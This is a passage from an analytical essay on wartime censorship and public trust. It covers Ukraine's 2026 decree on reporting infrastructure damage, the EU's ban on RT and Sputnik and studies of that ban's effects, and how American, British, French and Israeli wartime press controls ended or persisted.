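Distrust of the telethon does not seem to have spread to the army, which was the most exposed of the institutions whose news it carries because more than a third of the programme's conversations in February 2026 were about the fighting. Ukrinform's *Ukrainians trust Defense Forces most, prosecutors least* cites KIIS figures showing that 96 per cent of Ukrainians trusted the armed forces at the end of 2023 and 92 per cent a year later. Another pollster, the Razumkov Centre, also found 92 per cent in November 2025, according to the news agency UNN. People also trust the army as a source of news. In the Internews Ukraine survey, the channels of the General Staff and the Defence Ministry ranked in the top three sources, along with family and friends.

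Civilian institutions did much worse. In the Razumkov poll, 76 per cent distrusted the parliament and 73 per cent the government. This distrust can't safely be blamed on the telethon. Trust in the parliament was already very low before it tripled in 2022, and in December 2024 only 12 per cent of Ukrainians trusted the courts, which have no part in the programme.

Trust in the president has moved with events. Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians continue to trust president* (2026) reports that KIIS found 61 per cent trusting him in late January 2026, 53 per cent in mid-February and 62 per cent in early March. The February dip came mostly among people who had no firm view or were willing to consider withdrawing troops from the Donetsk region in return for security guarantees. The government's media policy hardly changed in those weeks.

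The March poll also comes close to measuring legitimacy. Ukraine does not hold elections under martial law, and Zelensky has stayed in office past the end of his five-year term. Only 12 per cent of Ukrainians wanted a vote before the fighting ended, and 69 per cent wanted to wait for a final peace agreement. Even among those who completely distrusted the president, just 35 per cent wanted elections during the war. Some of the others may have feared missile strikes on polling stations, but the result still suggests that most of these critics had lost trust in Zelensky without rejecting the wartime state's authority.

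### The move to Telegram

Many Ukrainians now get their news from Telegram, a messaging app on which anyone can run a public channel, often anonymously. In the 2025 survey 72 per cent used it for news, while the share using television for news had fallen to 33 per cent, from 85 per cent in 2015. Ukraine blocked the Russian social network VKontakte in 2017 but has left Telegram open, although its founder is Russian and the head of military intelligence has called it a threat to national security. Government bodies and the army also publish there.

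The IMI reports that the European Federation of Journalists asked the government to rethink the telethon, partly because audiences end up on anonymous Telegram channels that easily manipulate data. The timing suggests that distrust did not start the move to Telegram. Dutsyk and Umland cite a KIIS survey of December 2022 in which 63 per cent of Ukrainians used Telegram channels for political news, up from 36 per cent before the invasion. Most of the growth therefore came in the war's first ten months, when Ukrainians were still broadly united behind their leaders. Users mainly praised the app's convenience, speed and warnings of missile and drone attacks. About 24 per cent said they used it because it carried news that traditional media did not, and a more open television service might have kept them as viewers.

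Exposure to false content is harder to measure. More than half the people in the 2025 survey had met at least one of three narratives that the researchers treated as disinformation, such as the claim that Ukraine's mineral agreement with the United States puts the country under external control. On average, 46 per cent found them credible. One of the three, that martial law benefits the leadership by delaying elections, is partly a matter of opinion. The survey also asked people who knew that disinformation circulates to judge three news items, and only 6 per cent judged all three correctly. The published results do not separate Telegram users from television viewers, so they cannot show that moving from television to Telegram made Ukrainians easier to fool. There is better evidence that Telegram has directly harmed security, because Russian intelligence has used its channels to recruit young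 Ukrainians for sabotage.

### The rules before the 2026 decree

Outside television, Ukraine's wartime rules first restricted military information and enemy propaganda. In March 2022 parliament voted to ban media from justifying Russia's aggression or presenting it as a civil war (Richter, *Limiting freedom of information in times of war*, 2022). Zelensky signed a law that bars people from filming troop movements and the sites of shelling, on penalty of up to 12 years in prison, according to the IMI. Reporters who visit military facilities must hand over their pictures for checking if asked, and delete what they may not disclose (CEDEM, *Legal Guide for Journalists*, 2024).

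Two further rules covered infrastructure. Soon after the invasion the commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, banned disclosure of Russian strikes on military and critical infrastructure unless the military had already made them public. A 2023 decree called for measures against information that could reveal the location of critical facilities or sensitive technical details about them. Jyllands-Posten's *Zelenskyj vil begrænse mediers dækning af angreb på infrastruktur* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, describes the practice until late 2026 as a request to the media, which suggests that officials applied the prohibitions loosely.

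Independent journalists kept investigating the government. Sukhov (2026), in *Ukrainian media face pressure as they step up scrutiny of authorities*, reports that they put criticism on hold in 2022 but resumed within months, and that Ukraine rose seven places to 55th in the 2026 World Press Freedom Index. But lawsuits and online smear campaigns against them have also grown. In July 2026 a court banned a report on property owned by the brother of a senior law-enforcement official. A journalist who co-wrote it and was not covered by the order sent it to other newsrooms, and 27 published it. It drew 4 million views, far more than he thought it would have drawn without the ban. The Sydney newspapers had similarly defied their censor in April 1944.

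### The decree on damaged infrastructure

On 28 November 2026 Zelensky put into force a decision of the National Security and Defence Council on protecting infrastructure through the winter. Most of it concerns air defence, electronic jamming and protective construction. *Без світла, води та права знати* ("Without light, water and the right to know") (Dunina, 2026) describes a clause that requires the Cabinet to take urgent measures to ban media coverage of the consequences of damage to critical infrastructure and the time needed to restore it. The ban would also cover the stages and progress of protective construction at energy and other essential-service facilities.

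The government argues that such details help Russia choose its targets. This is a serious argument, because an enemy can learn from a published repair date when a second strike would undo the work, and from a report on unfinished shelters which transformers are still exposed. Price's wartime code in the United States also covered damage of this kind, but it let editors print whatever the proper authority had released. Zaluzhnyi's order contained a similar exception, but the new clause does not.

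The decree also covers reporting on the government's own performance, which the 2022 and 2023 rules did not. In the days before the decree, NV reported that a regional official had admitted protection for priority substations around Kyiv was only 55 per cent ready, and NV's article on the decree (2026) links to that story. A full ban would cover reports like this. Sukhov's *Is Ukraine's new reporting ban a security measure* (2026) notes reports of investigations into the alleged embezzlement of money meant for protecting energy facilities. Money.pl's *Kontrowersyjny dekret Zełenskiego* (2026) describes fears that the ban will hide official neglect.

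The decree itself sets no penalties. According to the IMI, whose objections Sukhov reports, it binds the executive and creates no new duties for the media, so an editor who ignores it commits no offence. The Cabinet must decide what happens next, and could limit what officials release, keep reporters away from certain sites, issue guidelines or propose a law with criminal penalties. The IMI also argues that Ukraine's constitution prohibits censorship, and that martial law permits the state to regulate certain outlets but not to ban whole topics. It says the phrase "consequences of destruction", taken literally, would cover a report that half a city has no heating.

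Events around the decree made its motive look worse. Shortly before Zelensky signed it, the leading news site *Ukrainska Pravda* said that the Security Service and a close ally of his were pressuring it. Dmytro Lytvyn, the president's communications adviser, then named the Security Service as one of the agencies that would decide how to carry out the ban. Days later, *Ukrainska Pravda* and NV lost the protected status that had exempted some of their staff from military service. Sukhov notes that the government was tightening the criteria across many industries, so the timing may be a coincidence. NV still had a grievance that could have coloured its reporting on the decree.

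Russian media had already falsely claimed that Ukraine banned journalists from publishing footage of missile strikes to hide the truth. Detector Media's *Fake Ukraine has banned journalists from publishing footage* responded that thousands of such photographs and videos were online, from both Ukrainian and foreign media. A broad ban would make the claim harder to rebut.

The decree is too recent for polls to show its effect on trust. Its practical weakness is that, by Lytvyn's own account, a large share of the posts the government wants to stop come from anonymous Telegram channels. Newspapers and broadcasters are much easier to restrain because they have names, offices and licences. If they may not say when the heating will come back on, residents will look for the answer on Telegram, where the government has the least control.

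## The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, prohibited the distribution of RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik, two news outlets that the Russian state controls. The ban took effect the next day. Researchers have since estimated how it affected pro-Russian posts and Europeans' opinion of the EU, so it is a more direct test of the critics' argument than either world war.

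### A sanction, not a media law

The Council imposed the ban under its foreign and security policy powers, in the same week that it closed EU airspace to Russian aircraft, rather than under broadcasting law, which member states largely run themselves. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) reproduces the ban's wording, which prohibits anyone from broadcasting "any content" by the listed outlets, or helping others to do so, whether by cable, satellite, internet provider, video platform or app. The ban also suspended the outlets' broadcasting licences. According to Euronews (2022), it covered RT's English, British, German, French and Spanish editions as well as Sputnik.

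The ban named publishers, not types of falsehood, so it covered RT's accurate reports along with its propaganda, and officials never had to decide whether a particular report was true. The outlets' staff could still do research and conduct interviews in the EU.

The Council said it would keep the ban until Russia ended its aggression and both Russia and its media outlets stopped conducting propaganda against the EU. The ban was first due to expire on 31 July 2022. The Council extended it on 26 July (Kukava, 2022, *Temporary Prohibition of Broadcasting of RT France in the EU*), and after repeated renewals it was still in force in 2026.

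A ban aimed at broadcasters now also covers private individuals. In Germany, three people face criminal proceedings for posting RT videos on a free website. In July 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that the ban applies to such sites, whether or not they make a profit and regardless of how much they post or for how long (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today*, 2026). Baldari (2026), in *Ban on broadcasting Russia Today*, adds that the ruling covers a site funded entirely by voluntary contributions from its users. Prosecuting someone for reposting a video is much more likely to look like punishing an opinion than is taking a foreign state's channel off the air.

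German regulators had also acted against RT under national law. In June 2026 a Berlin court upheld the regional media regulator's order against RT's German subsidiary. Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer (2026), in *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen* ("Ban, sanction, punish"), consider the case of minor importance by now because the EU sanctions have already made Russian state media much less relevant in the Union.

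### Why the court upheld the ban

RT France, owned by a Moscow organisation funded almost entirely by the Russian state, sued the Council on 8 March 2022. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case, and dismissed the whole claim on 27 July. Six member states had intervened on the Council's side.

RT France argued that the Council had no power to act, since France already had a broadcasting regulator. The General Court rejected this argument, according to the court's own summary, *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France’s application* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022). The judges held that the Council has wide discretion in foreign policy and could apply a ban more uniformly across the Union than national regulators could.

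RT France also complained that the EU had not heard its side before the ban. The court accepted that it had not, but thought the urgency excused this, because war had broken out on the EU's borders and a delay could have made the measure pointless. The outlet could still challenge the decision afterwards, as it was doing.

On free expression, the judges asked whether the restriction had a basis in law, left the core of the right intact, served a legitimate public aim and was proportionate. They found that the Council had two such aims, protecting public order and security from a systematic propaganda campaign and pressing Russia to end the war. They concluded from the Council's evidence of RT France's output that the channel had supported Russian policy before the invasion and justified the attack afterwards. RT France's own examples did not persuade them that its coverage was balanced overall.

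The judges also stressed that the ban was temporary and reversible when they considered RT France's freedom to run a business. This argument has weakened. The court excused the lack of a hearing partly because the EU was reacting to a war that seemed likely to be short, but the ban is still in force after more than four years and is temporary only formally.

Journalists had objected before the ban took effect. In a statement headed "Fighting Disinformation with Censorship Is a Mistake", the European Federation of Journalists, the continent's largest journalists' association, called the ban "a complete break with democratic guarantees" and warned that it could backfire with people who followed the outlets. The main Dutch journalists' union challenged the ban in court. After the ruling in RT France's case, the legal scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *RT France v. Council*, called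 the court's treatment of free expression arguably "deeply-problematic". Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told critics that the EU had no place for manipulation that justified Russia's war.

Each side had a point about fair procedure. A court heard RT France within five months, examined evidence and gave reasons, which is far more than the American Post Office did for Eugene Debs's newspapers in 1917. But the outlet could speak only after the decision, and its audience had no say. Most of that audience probably heard about the ban but not about the judgment, which came out in late July.

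### Measuring the effect on Twitter

The fullest study of the ban is the June 2026 version of *Censorship in Democracy*, by Marcel Caesmann, Matteo Grigoletto and Lorenz Gschwent of the universities of Zurich, Bern and Duisburg-Essen. It analyses 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 Twitter (now X) users in seven countries. Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy applied the EU ban. Users in Britain and Switzerland, which had no ban at the time, served as the comparison group. The analysis ends on 15 March, two weeks after the EU ban began, because Britain banned the outlets on 18 March.

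RT and Sputnik were prominent enough for their removal to matter. The researchers measured how easily users could reach an account through chains of mentions in the conversation about the war. By this measure, the two together ranked about level with *Der Spiegel* and above *Le Monde*. Twitter hid their accounts from users in the EU, and a simple VPN, which disguises a user's location, did not get round the block. Mentions of the outlets fell by more than half in the EU countries and rose by about a third in Britain and Switzerland.

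The team used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to label each tweet pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. They checked the labels against a separate measure of how closely a tweet's language resembled that of Russian and Ukrainian government accounts. The main results held with either measure.

The researchers first looked at "connected" users, about 6 per cent of the sample, who had interacted with the outlets before the ban, or with someone who had. They extended the difference-in-differences method by measuring the gap between connected and unconnected users in the same group of countries, then comparing how much that gap changed inside and outside the EU. This removes anything that affected all EU users equally, such as a general reaction to the arrival of refugees.

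After the ban, connected EU users posted 21.7 per cent fewer pro-Russian tweets than this comparison predicted. They had been posting about one every two days, so the drop was roughly one tweet per person every nine days.

Among all EU users, the number of pro-Russian tweets fell by 13.6 per cent relative to users outside the EU. Their total number of tweets about the war fell by only about half as much, so most people had not simply lost interest. A change in mood across the EU could also have caused the fall in pro-Russian tweets, which makes this second estimate less secure. The researchers answer that the fall was about 22 per cent among users close to the outlets and 8 per cent among more distant ones, whereas a general change of mood should have affected both groups equally. The number of anti-Russian tweets did not change systematically.

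When the researchers left out France, which had more connected users than any other country, the estimated effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. RT and Sputnik may have focused more on Britain and Switzerland after the EU banned them. If that raised pro-Russian posting there, the comparison makes the ban look more effective than it was.

### Why people who never cited RT posted less

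Most of the fall came from pro-Russian tweets that never mentioned RT or Sputnik. These fell by 13.1 per cent and account for nearly all of the total. Tweets that cited or linked to the outlets fell by about 68 per cent, but only 356 users had ever posted any.

The researchers' explanation is that the outlets set the agenda for other pro-Russian users. Each day RT supplied stories and arguments that anyone could rephrase, and its involvement showed that the Kremlin approved of them. Without it, people who wanted to defend the invasion had to find their own material. Their evidence is that the share of EU users' tweets on the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17 per cent, from about 8 tweets in 100 to under 7. People still tweeted about as many different topics as before, but those topics matched RT's less often.

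Other suppliers did not fill the gap. Users who had posted pro-Russian tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban cut their output by 14.5 per cent, and their tweets did not attract significantly more likes, replies or retweets. There was also no sign that the Russian state news agency TASS, which the EU had not yet banned, took RT's place.

Among these active users, the decline came entirely from those whose tweets had drawn the most attention. They may have depended most on RT's material. They may also have seen the EU remove the two most visible pro-Russian voices and worried that they would be next. The researchers call both explanations speculative, but the difference matters for legitimacy. If people stopped for lack of material, the ban did what the Council intended, but if they stopped out of fear, it also silenced private citizens whom no rule had forbidden to speak,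 as the Espionage Act probably did in 1918.

### The earlier drafts

The results have changed between versions of the paper, so readers should treat the exact percentages with caution.

| Version | Sample | Main estimate | Did other suppliers fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 775,616 tweets, 133,276 users | Average slant moved away from Russia, but the effect faded within two weeks | Possibly, among the most active |
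| September 2025 | 677,780 tweets, 146,633 users | 10.9% fewer pro-Russian tweets per active user-day | No evidence |
| June 2026 | 677,780 tweets, 146,633 users | 21.7% fewer among connected users, 13.6% fewer among all EU users | No evidence |

The June 2024 draft of *Censorship in Democracy* was much less favourable to the ban. It found that the language of people who had interacted with RT became less pro-Russian at once, but that the effect faded after a few days and was no longer clear in the second week. Over the two weeks as a whole, these people did not post significantly fewer plainly pro-Russian tweets. The most active suppliers of pro-Russian content seemed unaffected, and those at the very top may have posted more, although the researchers urged caution because this top group was so small.

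The 2024 draft reported that slant fell by 63 per cent among people who had interacted with RT. This looks far larger than any result in the later versions because the average started close to zero, which made a small change a large percentage. The actual shift was about 0.04 of a standard deviation.

Several changes of method could explain why the versions disagree. The 2024 draft used only English-language tweets, so 61 per cent of its users were in Britain or Switzerland, and its EU users were people who discussed the war in a foreign language or lived abroad. In the 2026 sample, EU users outnumber the others by about three to two. The 2024 draft measured how close a tweet's wording was to that of the two governments, while the later paper mainly counts pro-Russian tweets. The draft also counted only direct contact with RT as a connection.

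The 2026 version has the better sample for judging an EU ban, and its day-by-day estimates show the fall among connected users persisting through most of the two weeks. But neither version shows whether the effect lasted a month. The team could not extend its data because Twitter ended the free access researchers had relied on in 2023. The study also cannot show whether people moved to Telegram or changed their minds about the war.

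### What the ban cost the EU

In July 2025 Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent ran a survey experiment to look for negative effects of the EU's 2022 ban on RT and Sputnik. They recruited 900 people through the online panel Prolific, 300 each in Germany, France and Italy. Everyone read two short texts about EU support for Ukraine, one on emergency aid and one on financial assistance. Half of them, chosen at random, also read a paragraph explaining that the ban covered television, radio, websites and social media, and that penalties included fines and the loss of operating licences.

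Everyone then rated several statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers had announced in advance that they would combine the ratings for "The European Union protects freedom of speech" and "The EU does not guarantee the independence of the media" into one score, with the second statement reverse-scored. They mixed in questions about refugees, aid and sanctions so that respondents would not guess the purpose.

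People who had read about the ban scored the EU about 0.12 of a point lower than people who had not. This difference was small compared with how much opinions varied. The standard deviation of the scores was about 1.3 points, so the difference was only 0.09 of a standard deviation. The same difference would result if one person in eight marked the EU down by a single step on both statements and the other seven answered as before.

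The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. If reading about the ban had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large in nearly one survey in ten. Researchers usually want less than one in twenty. The result meets that stricter standard if one tests only for a fall, which the researchers justify by saying they had predicted the direction beforehand. It also depends on adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics, as they had planned to do. If they adjust only for the language of the survey and respondents' earlier satisfaction with EU democracy, chance would produce such a gap about one time in seven.

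Most of the fall came from the question about freedom of speech, where the result was clearer. Answers about media independence also moved down, but not significantly.

The survey was too small to measure an effect of this size well. The researchers had planned it to detect a difference of at least 0.2 of a standard deviation, more than twice what they found. On one decoy question, people who had read about the ban rated the EU's protection of refugees higher, though nothing in the paragraph they read concerned refugees. That difference was larger and more clearly significant than the main finding, but the researchers reasonably attributed it to chance because they had asked so many questions. The free speech result could also be due to chance, though this is less likely because they had specified it in advance. A larger survey would need to confirm it.

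### Did the damage spread to institutions?

The survey also asked whether people tended to trust the EU, the European Commission, their national parliament and their national government. Reading about the ban made no significant difference to their answers. Among those who had read about it, trust in the EU was about one percentage point lower and trust in the Commission about three points higher. Reading about the ban also did not affect agreement that the EU respects democratic norms under pressure.

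These results make a collapse of trust unlikely, but they cannot exclude a small loss. With about 800 usable answers, the margin of error on trust in the EU was nearly five points either way, so a real fall of five points could have gone unnoticed. The survey also had no questions about whether the EU had the right to impose the ban, or whether respondents would obey a similar rule that they disliked, which are the questions that bear most directly on legitimacy.

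Someone who learns that the EU has banned two news outlets may rate its protection of free speech a little lower because that seems accurate, without losing trust in the EU. The same person may think the ban was right. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate this kind of response from a loss of trust.

The fall came mainly from people who placed themselves in the political centre. Those on the left showed no comparable reaction, and those on the right, if anything, moved slightly the other way. If this pattern is real, it ought to worry governments, because they often take centrists' support for granted. In a separate breakdown, the effect was similarly concentrated among people who were already satisfied with democracy in the EU.

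But the researchers had not planned to compare political groups, and only 182 respondents were centrists, about half of whom had read about the ban. When researchers divide a small sample in several ways after the fact, one group will often stand out by chance. Only 87 respondents were on the right, too few to say much about them. The finding is a good reason to run another survey, but it is too weak to guide policy.

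The survey's most important gap is that it probably included few of RT's own viewers, because it recruited members of the general public. The journalists' federation had warned about the effect on people who followed the banned outlets, and after the First World War the measurable reaction to school bans on German came from the families they targeted. A group that made up 2 per cent of the population could have lost all faith in the EU without visibly changing the survey's averages. The survey also took place more than three years after the ban, so anger that had faded by 2025 would not show up. Some respondents may already have had the ban in mind, which would make the effect of reading about it look smaller.

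### Ukraine's block on VKontakte

Ukraine had imposed a broader ban five years earlier. In May 2017 President Petro Poroshenko used sanctions, as the EU did in 2022, to order internet providers to block the Russian social network VKontakte, then one of the most popular websites in the country. Millions of Ukrainians used VKontakte for ordinary conversation, whereas RT and Sputnik mainly published their own material.

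In *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (2022), the political scientist Yevgeniy Golovchenko found that the block reduced activity on the network, even though most users could have bypassed it legally and with little technical difficulty. It affected users with pro-Russian ties as well as others, so a little inconvenience seems to have put off even many of the people most attached to the banned source. In the Twitter study, the most committed pro-Russian posters also cut back in 2022.

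NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, reported, however, that the users who remained on VKontakte became more radical as a group. This may mean that the block pushed people towards extreme views, as its critics would predict, but the same pattern could appear if moderates left at a higher rate than radicals. If 20 of 100 users hold radical views, and 60 moderates and 10 radicals leave, then 10 of the remaining 30 are radical. The share rises from a fifth to a third even though nobody's views have changed.

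Either way, the block left a smaller audience in which moderate voices were scarcer. A government might accept that trade-off if it aims to protect the majority from propaganda. Golovchenko's research covers what people did online, not whether Ukrainians who lost their accounts thought less of the state that had blocked them.

### When people catch the censor

Two studies of autocracies give clearer evidence of what can happen once people notice that a government is hiding something. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2020), by Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula, covers East Germany in the weeks before the 1989 revolution. Large numbers of people were leaving for the West, and state television censored news of the exodus, but most households could also receive West German channels. Gläßel and Paula combined weekly surveys of how viewers rated state television with daily records of West German news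 coverage. Viewers turned against the state's coverage when conflicting Western reports exposed the censorship.

Chengli Wang and Haifeng Huang ran survey experiments in China on a related tactic, in which the authorities dismiss a true report as fake. *When "Fake News" Becomes Real* (2021) found that when people learned the government had denied something true, they found it less credible and were less satisfied with it.

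Citizens do not always look for what the censor has hidden. *Censorship in Democracy* cites another Chinese experiment, in which Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave participants access to the uncensored internet. Access alone had little effect on participants' beliefs and attitudes, which changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to read normally blocked outlets. East Germans, by contrast, needed only to change the channel, and a contradiction about a crisis that affected their own neighbours was hard to miss.

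These findings apply only partly to the EU ban. The East German and Chinese governments were hiding facts about their own conduct, while the EU openly removed another government's propaganda. Europeans could also read about the war in hundreds of independent outlets, including many that criticised the ban. They had no secret to discover, which may be one reason the survey found such a small reaction.

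Expectations also differ, though it is unclear which way this cuts. People in an autocracy already expect censorship, so one more example may not surprise them. Europeans expect their institutions to respect free speech and may be more disappointed by a breach. But they can also complain, sue or vote against the people responsible, and having an outlet for their anger may reduce the harm to the system as a whole.

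The East German result would apply more directly if a democracy suppressed a report that embarrassed its own officials and voters could confirm the report elsewhere. Ukraine's proposed ban on reporting damage to power stations risks creating that situation.

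## How wartime controls ended, and which ones lasted

Governments usually introduce wartime controls on speech as temporary measures. People who accept a control as temporary may object if it stays, so how it ends, like how it begins, can affect a government's legitimacy. Some democratic governments dropped their controls within days of victory. Others repealed a law but did not release people imprisoned under it, or kept the control and found new reasons for it.

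### The office that planned its own closure

In 1944 Byron Price asked the State Department for advice on what should happen to American censorship after Germany collapsed, though he thought it too early for firm decisions. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, he cancelled the restrictions on radio programmes and issued a shorter final code, which dropped or relaxed about twenty clauses, according to Sweeney's *Secrets of Victory* (2001).

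In June Price asked President Harry Truman to end voluntary censorship on the day the government announced Japan's defeat. Price's staff wrote a manual, the "V-J Book", on how to shut down the postal and cable stations and store their documents. He also publicly promised that press censorship would stop one hour after Truman announced victory.

Japan stopped fighting on 14 August, but its formal surrender was about two weeks away, and Price was unsure whether to wait for it before ending censorship. The next morning he telephoned the president's press secretary and asked him to put the order in front of Truman at once. Truman signed it that day. The order, which McDaniel reprints, ended both press censorship and the censorship of international messages, and gave most of the staff 30 days' notice.

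An executive order of 28 September, *Termination of the Office of Censorship* (Truman, 1945), kept the Office open until 15 November only to wind up its affairs, then transferred its records and remaining staff to the Treasury. The order did not cancel proceedings or forfeitures under the law on international communications, so people who had broken the wartime rules on letters and cables could still be penalized.

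In the last days of the war, the army and the White House asked whether the Office would request that journalists keep quiet about the atomic bomb even after the Office closed. Price refused. He told a member of the public that he had wanted to get rid of censorship "as soon as the harm began to overbalance the military benefit". Congress instead protected the secret with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government legal control over information about nuclear weapons.

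Some wartime practices continued outside Price's Office. In December 1945 Time reported that the American commander at the French port of Le Havre was demanding to see correspondents' stories, because reports of friction between soldiers and local people had caused embarrassment. The army also persuaded the main cable companies to keep secretly handing over international telegrams, as they had under wartime censorship. This operation, called Shamrock, lasted until 1975, when a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated it. Reading telegrams is surveillance, not censorship, but Americans who learned of it thirty years later had reason to feel that wartime controls had not ended as fully as announced.

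When McDaniel wrote his thesis in 1972, a presidential order also still kept many of the Office's own files closed, and only government agencies with a legitimate interest could see others. For a generation, historians had to judge the Office largely from its publications and the memories of the people who ran it.

### Price's advice, and the call in 1962

In August 1945 Price gave Truman a 25-page plan for censorship in a future war, which recommended the same system again, with a civilian in charge and voluntary arrangements for the press and radio. In its best-known sentence, which Sweeney quotes, Price argued that a government should let only people who dislike censorship work as censors. Price had held the job for 44 months, and his behaviour in August 1945 illustrates the principle fairly well. An official who enjoyed the work could have found good reasons to wait for the formal surrender,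 or to agree to the army's request about the bomb.

Price repeated the sentence in his final report to the government. According to the Evening Post's *Must Be Limited* (1945), he also warned in the report that censors must never touch editorial opinion, because that would destroy "the respect of the censored" and bring down the whole structure. He meant editors, whose cooperation his system needed. His warning resembles Tyler's finding that people comply more readily with authorities they regard as fair, though Price drew on experience rather than surveys.

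In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy telephoned Price, by then 71 and retired, and asked him to direct censorship again if the naval blockade of Cuba led to war with the Soviet Union. Price "reluctantly agreed", according to *Byron Price*, a profile by his college fraternity, Phi Delta Theta. The crisis passed, and he never had to serve. The arrangement let the government prepare for press censorship without imposing any.

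### Repeal before release

The resolution that repealed the Sedition Act became law on 3 March 1921, the day before Woodrow Wilson left office, though many accounts date the repeal to December 1920. It restored the 1917 wording of the Espionage Act but did not free anyone already convicted.

The prisoners depended on successive presidents for their release. Abrams and three of his co-defendants got out in November 1921 on condition that they leave for Soviet Russia. A month later Harding commuted the sentences of Eugene Debs and 23 others. A commutation shortens a sentence but leaves the conviction in place, so Debs did not regain the civil rights he had lost. Harding's successor, Calvin Coolidge, released the last of the federal prisoners in December 1923.

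In December 1933, fifteen years after the Armistice, Franklin Roosevelt pardoned people who had completed their sentences under the Espionage Act and the wartime draft law, which restored their civil rights. Debs had died in 1926, and Congress restored his citizenship only in 1976. In 2006, Montana's governor pardoned 78 people convicted under the state's 1918 sedition law, long after they could benefit.

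None of these acts of clemency came with compensation. They were also not an official finding that the prosecutions had been wrong, because a president can free a prisoner out of mercy and still think the verdict correct. Someone who believed in 1918 that the courts were punishing honest opinion had little reason to think in 1923 that the government now agreed.

### Lapse with the emergency

Some governments tied their controls to the war itself, expecting them to end with it, which left officials to decide when the war was over. France had placed censorship under the state of siege, a kind of martial law, and the government lifted it on 12 October 1919, eleven months after the Armistice. French newspapers therefore covered the negotiation of the Treaty of Versailles under censorship. Censorship ended before the general election that November.

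Britain closed its Press Bureau in the spring of 1919, but the war did not officially end until 31 August 1921, a date Parliament had let ministers choose. Until then the government could keep many of its regulations under the Defence of the Realm Act, even if it no longer employed press censors to apply them.

Parliament did better in August 1939, when it put a sunset clause in the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, under which ministers issued the Defence Regulations. The Act would expire after one year unless both Houses agreed to extend it for another, and each extension had the same limit. It lapsed in February 1946. The Ministry of Information had already closed its Censorship Division in August 1945, according to Irving and Townend's *Censorship and National Security*. The division had dealt with about 650,000 news stories and sought only four prosecutions for deliberate breaches, so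 there were few punishments to undo.

The annual vote gave members of Parliament a regular chance to object, but it was never a hard test of the sunset clause. Hardly anyone wanted the powers to end while German bombers were overhead, and ministers had no strong reason to keep the press controls once Germany and Japan had surrendered. The test is harder when a government still wants the power after the emergency is over.

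### Laws and notices that stayed

The Espionage Act of 1917 had no end date. Its clauses on false statements, insubordination and obstructing recruitment are still law, with a maximum sentence of twenty years, but they apply only when the country is at war. The Supreme Court's 1969 ruling on advocacy of lawbreaking has also made them very hard to use against political speech. Prosecutors now rely on other parts of the Act, which cover national defence secrets, mainly against people who leak documents. In peacetime, the Act therefore affects journalists more than agitators. In 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence secrets.

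The British notice system, which dates from 1912, has lasted even longer. The notices are now called Defence and Security Media Advisory notices, and a committee of officials and media representatives oversees them. A handful of standing notices cover subjects such as military operations, weapons and the work of the intelligence agencies, and editors can ask the committee's secretary for advice on a particular story. Ignoring the advice is not an offence in itself, but publishing the information may break other laws.

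The notices have outlived two world wars, and no public campaign to abolish them has come close to the scale of the campaign to free Debs. They carry no penalty and don't restrict opinion, and the standing notices are public. Irving and Townend worry that an advisory system designed for newspapers has struggled to cope with digital media, so the state has added other measures, including partly secret trials, in which the press has fewer safeguards.

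### Israel's military censor

Israel's censorship dates to the 1930s, when the British authorities in Palestine wanted to control how the Arabic press covered the conflict there, according to *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026) in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). Israel kept the British emergency regulations at independence in 1948, and a unit of army intelligence now applies them. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025) reports that journalists must submit reports on security matters before publication. In 1989 Israel's Supreme Court narrowed the censor's power by ruling that it may ban a report only if the report is nearly certain to cause real harm to security.

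Israel's military censor has been busiest in recent years. It banned 613 articles in 2023 and cut parts of another 2,703, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade*. In 2024 the figures rose to 1,635 and 6,265, according to the magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship*. CJR reports the magazine's finding that the censor intervened in 38 per cent of the items it received that year. In 2025 it banned about two articles a day and changed thirteen more, the second-highest level in fifteen years of records, according to *15 articles par jour* (2026), a French translation of the magazine's latest count. Interventions rose and fell with the fighting, and +972 Magazine found that they peaked during the war with Iran.

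Readers cannot tell from these numbers how many of the cuts protected soldiers and how many protected reputations, because news outlets are not supposed to reveal that the censor has changed a story. In August 2025, for example, the news site Walla reported that the prime minister's office at military headquarters in Tel Aviv was unusable and needed repairs, but did not say what had damaged it. Almost all readers probably suspected an Iranian strike, since Israel and Iran had recently been firing missiles at each other.

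There is little sign that the censor has cost the Israeli government the support of most Jewish citizens. Oren Persico, who writes for the Israeli media-watch site The Seventh Eye, told CJR that the public would "rather have a harsher censorship". The *Haaretz* columnist Gideon Levy blamed the lack of coverage of suffering in Gaza more on journalists' own restraint than on the censor, and said that some reporters take pride in the censor's approval. These are two critics' judgements, not survey results. Levy also cited 93 per cent support among Jewish Israelis for the 2026 war with Iran. Popular support for the war may explain the tolerance for the censor, as it may have in the United States in 1943.

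### The law against Al Jazeera

Israel's parliament passed a law in April 2024 that lets ministers shut down foreign broadcasters they consider a threat to state security. Its main target was Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based network that Israeli officials accuse of spreading propaganda for Palestinian armed groups. The vote was 70 to 10, according to *Israeli lawmakers approve bill to bar Al Jazeera news broadcast*, an AFP report published by Dawn.

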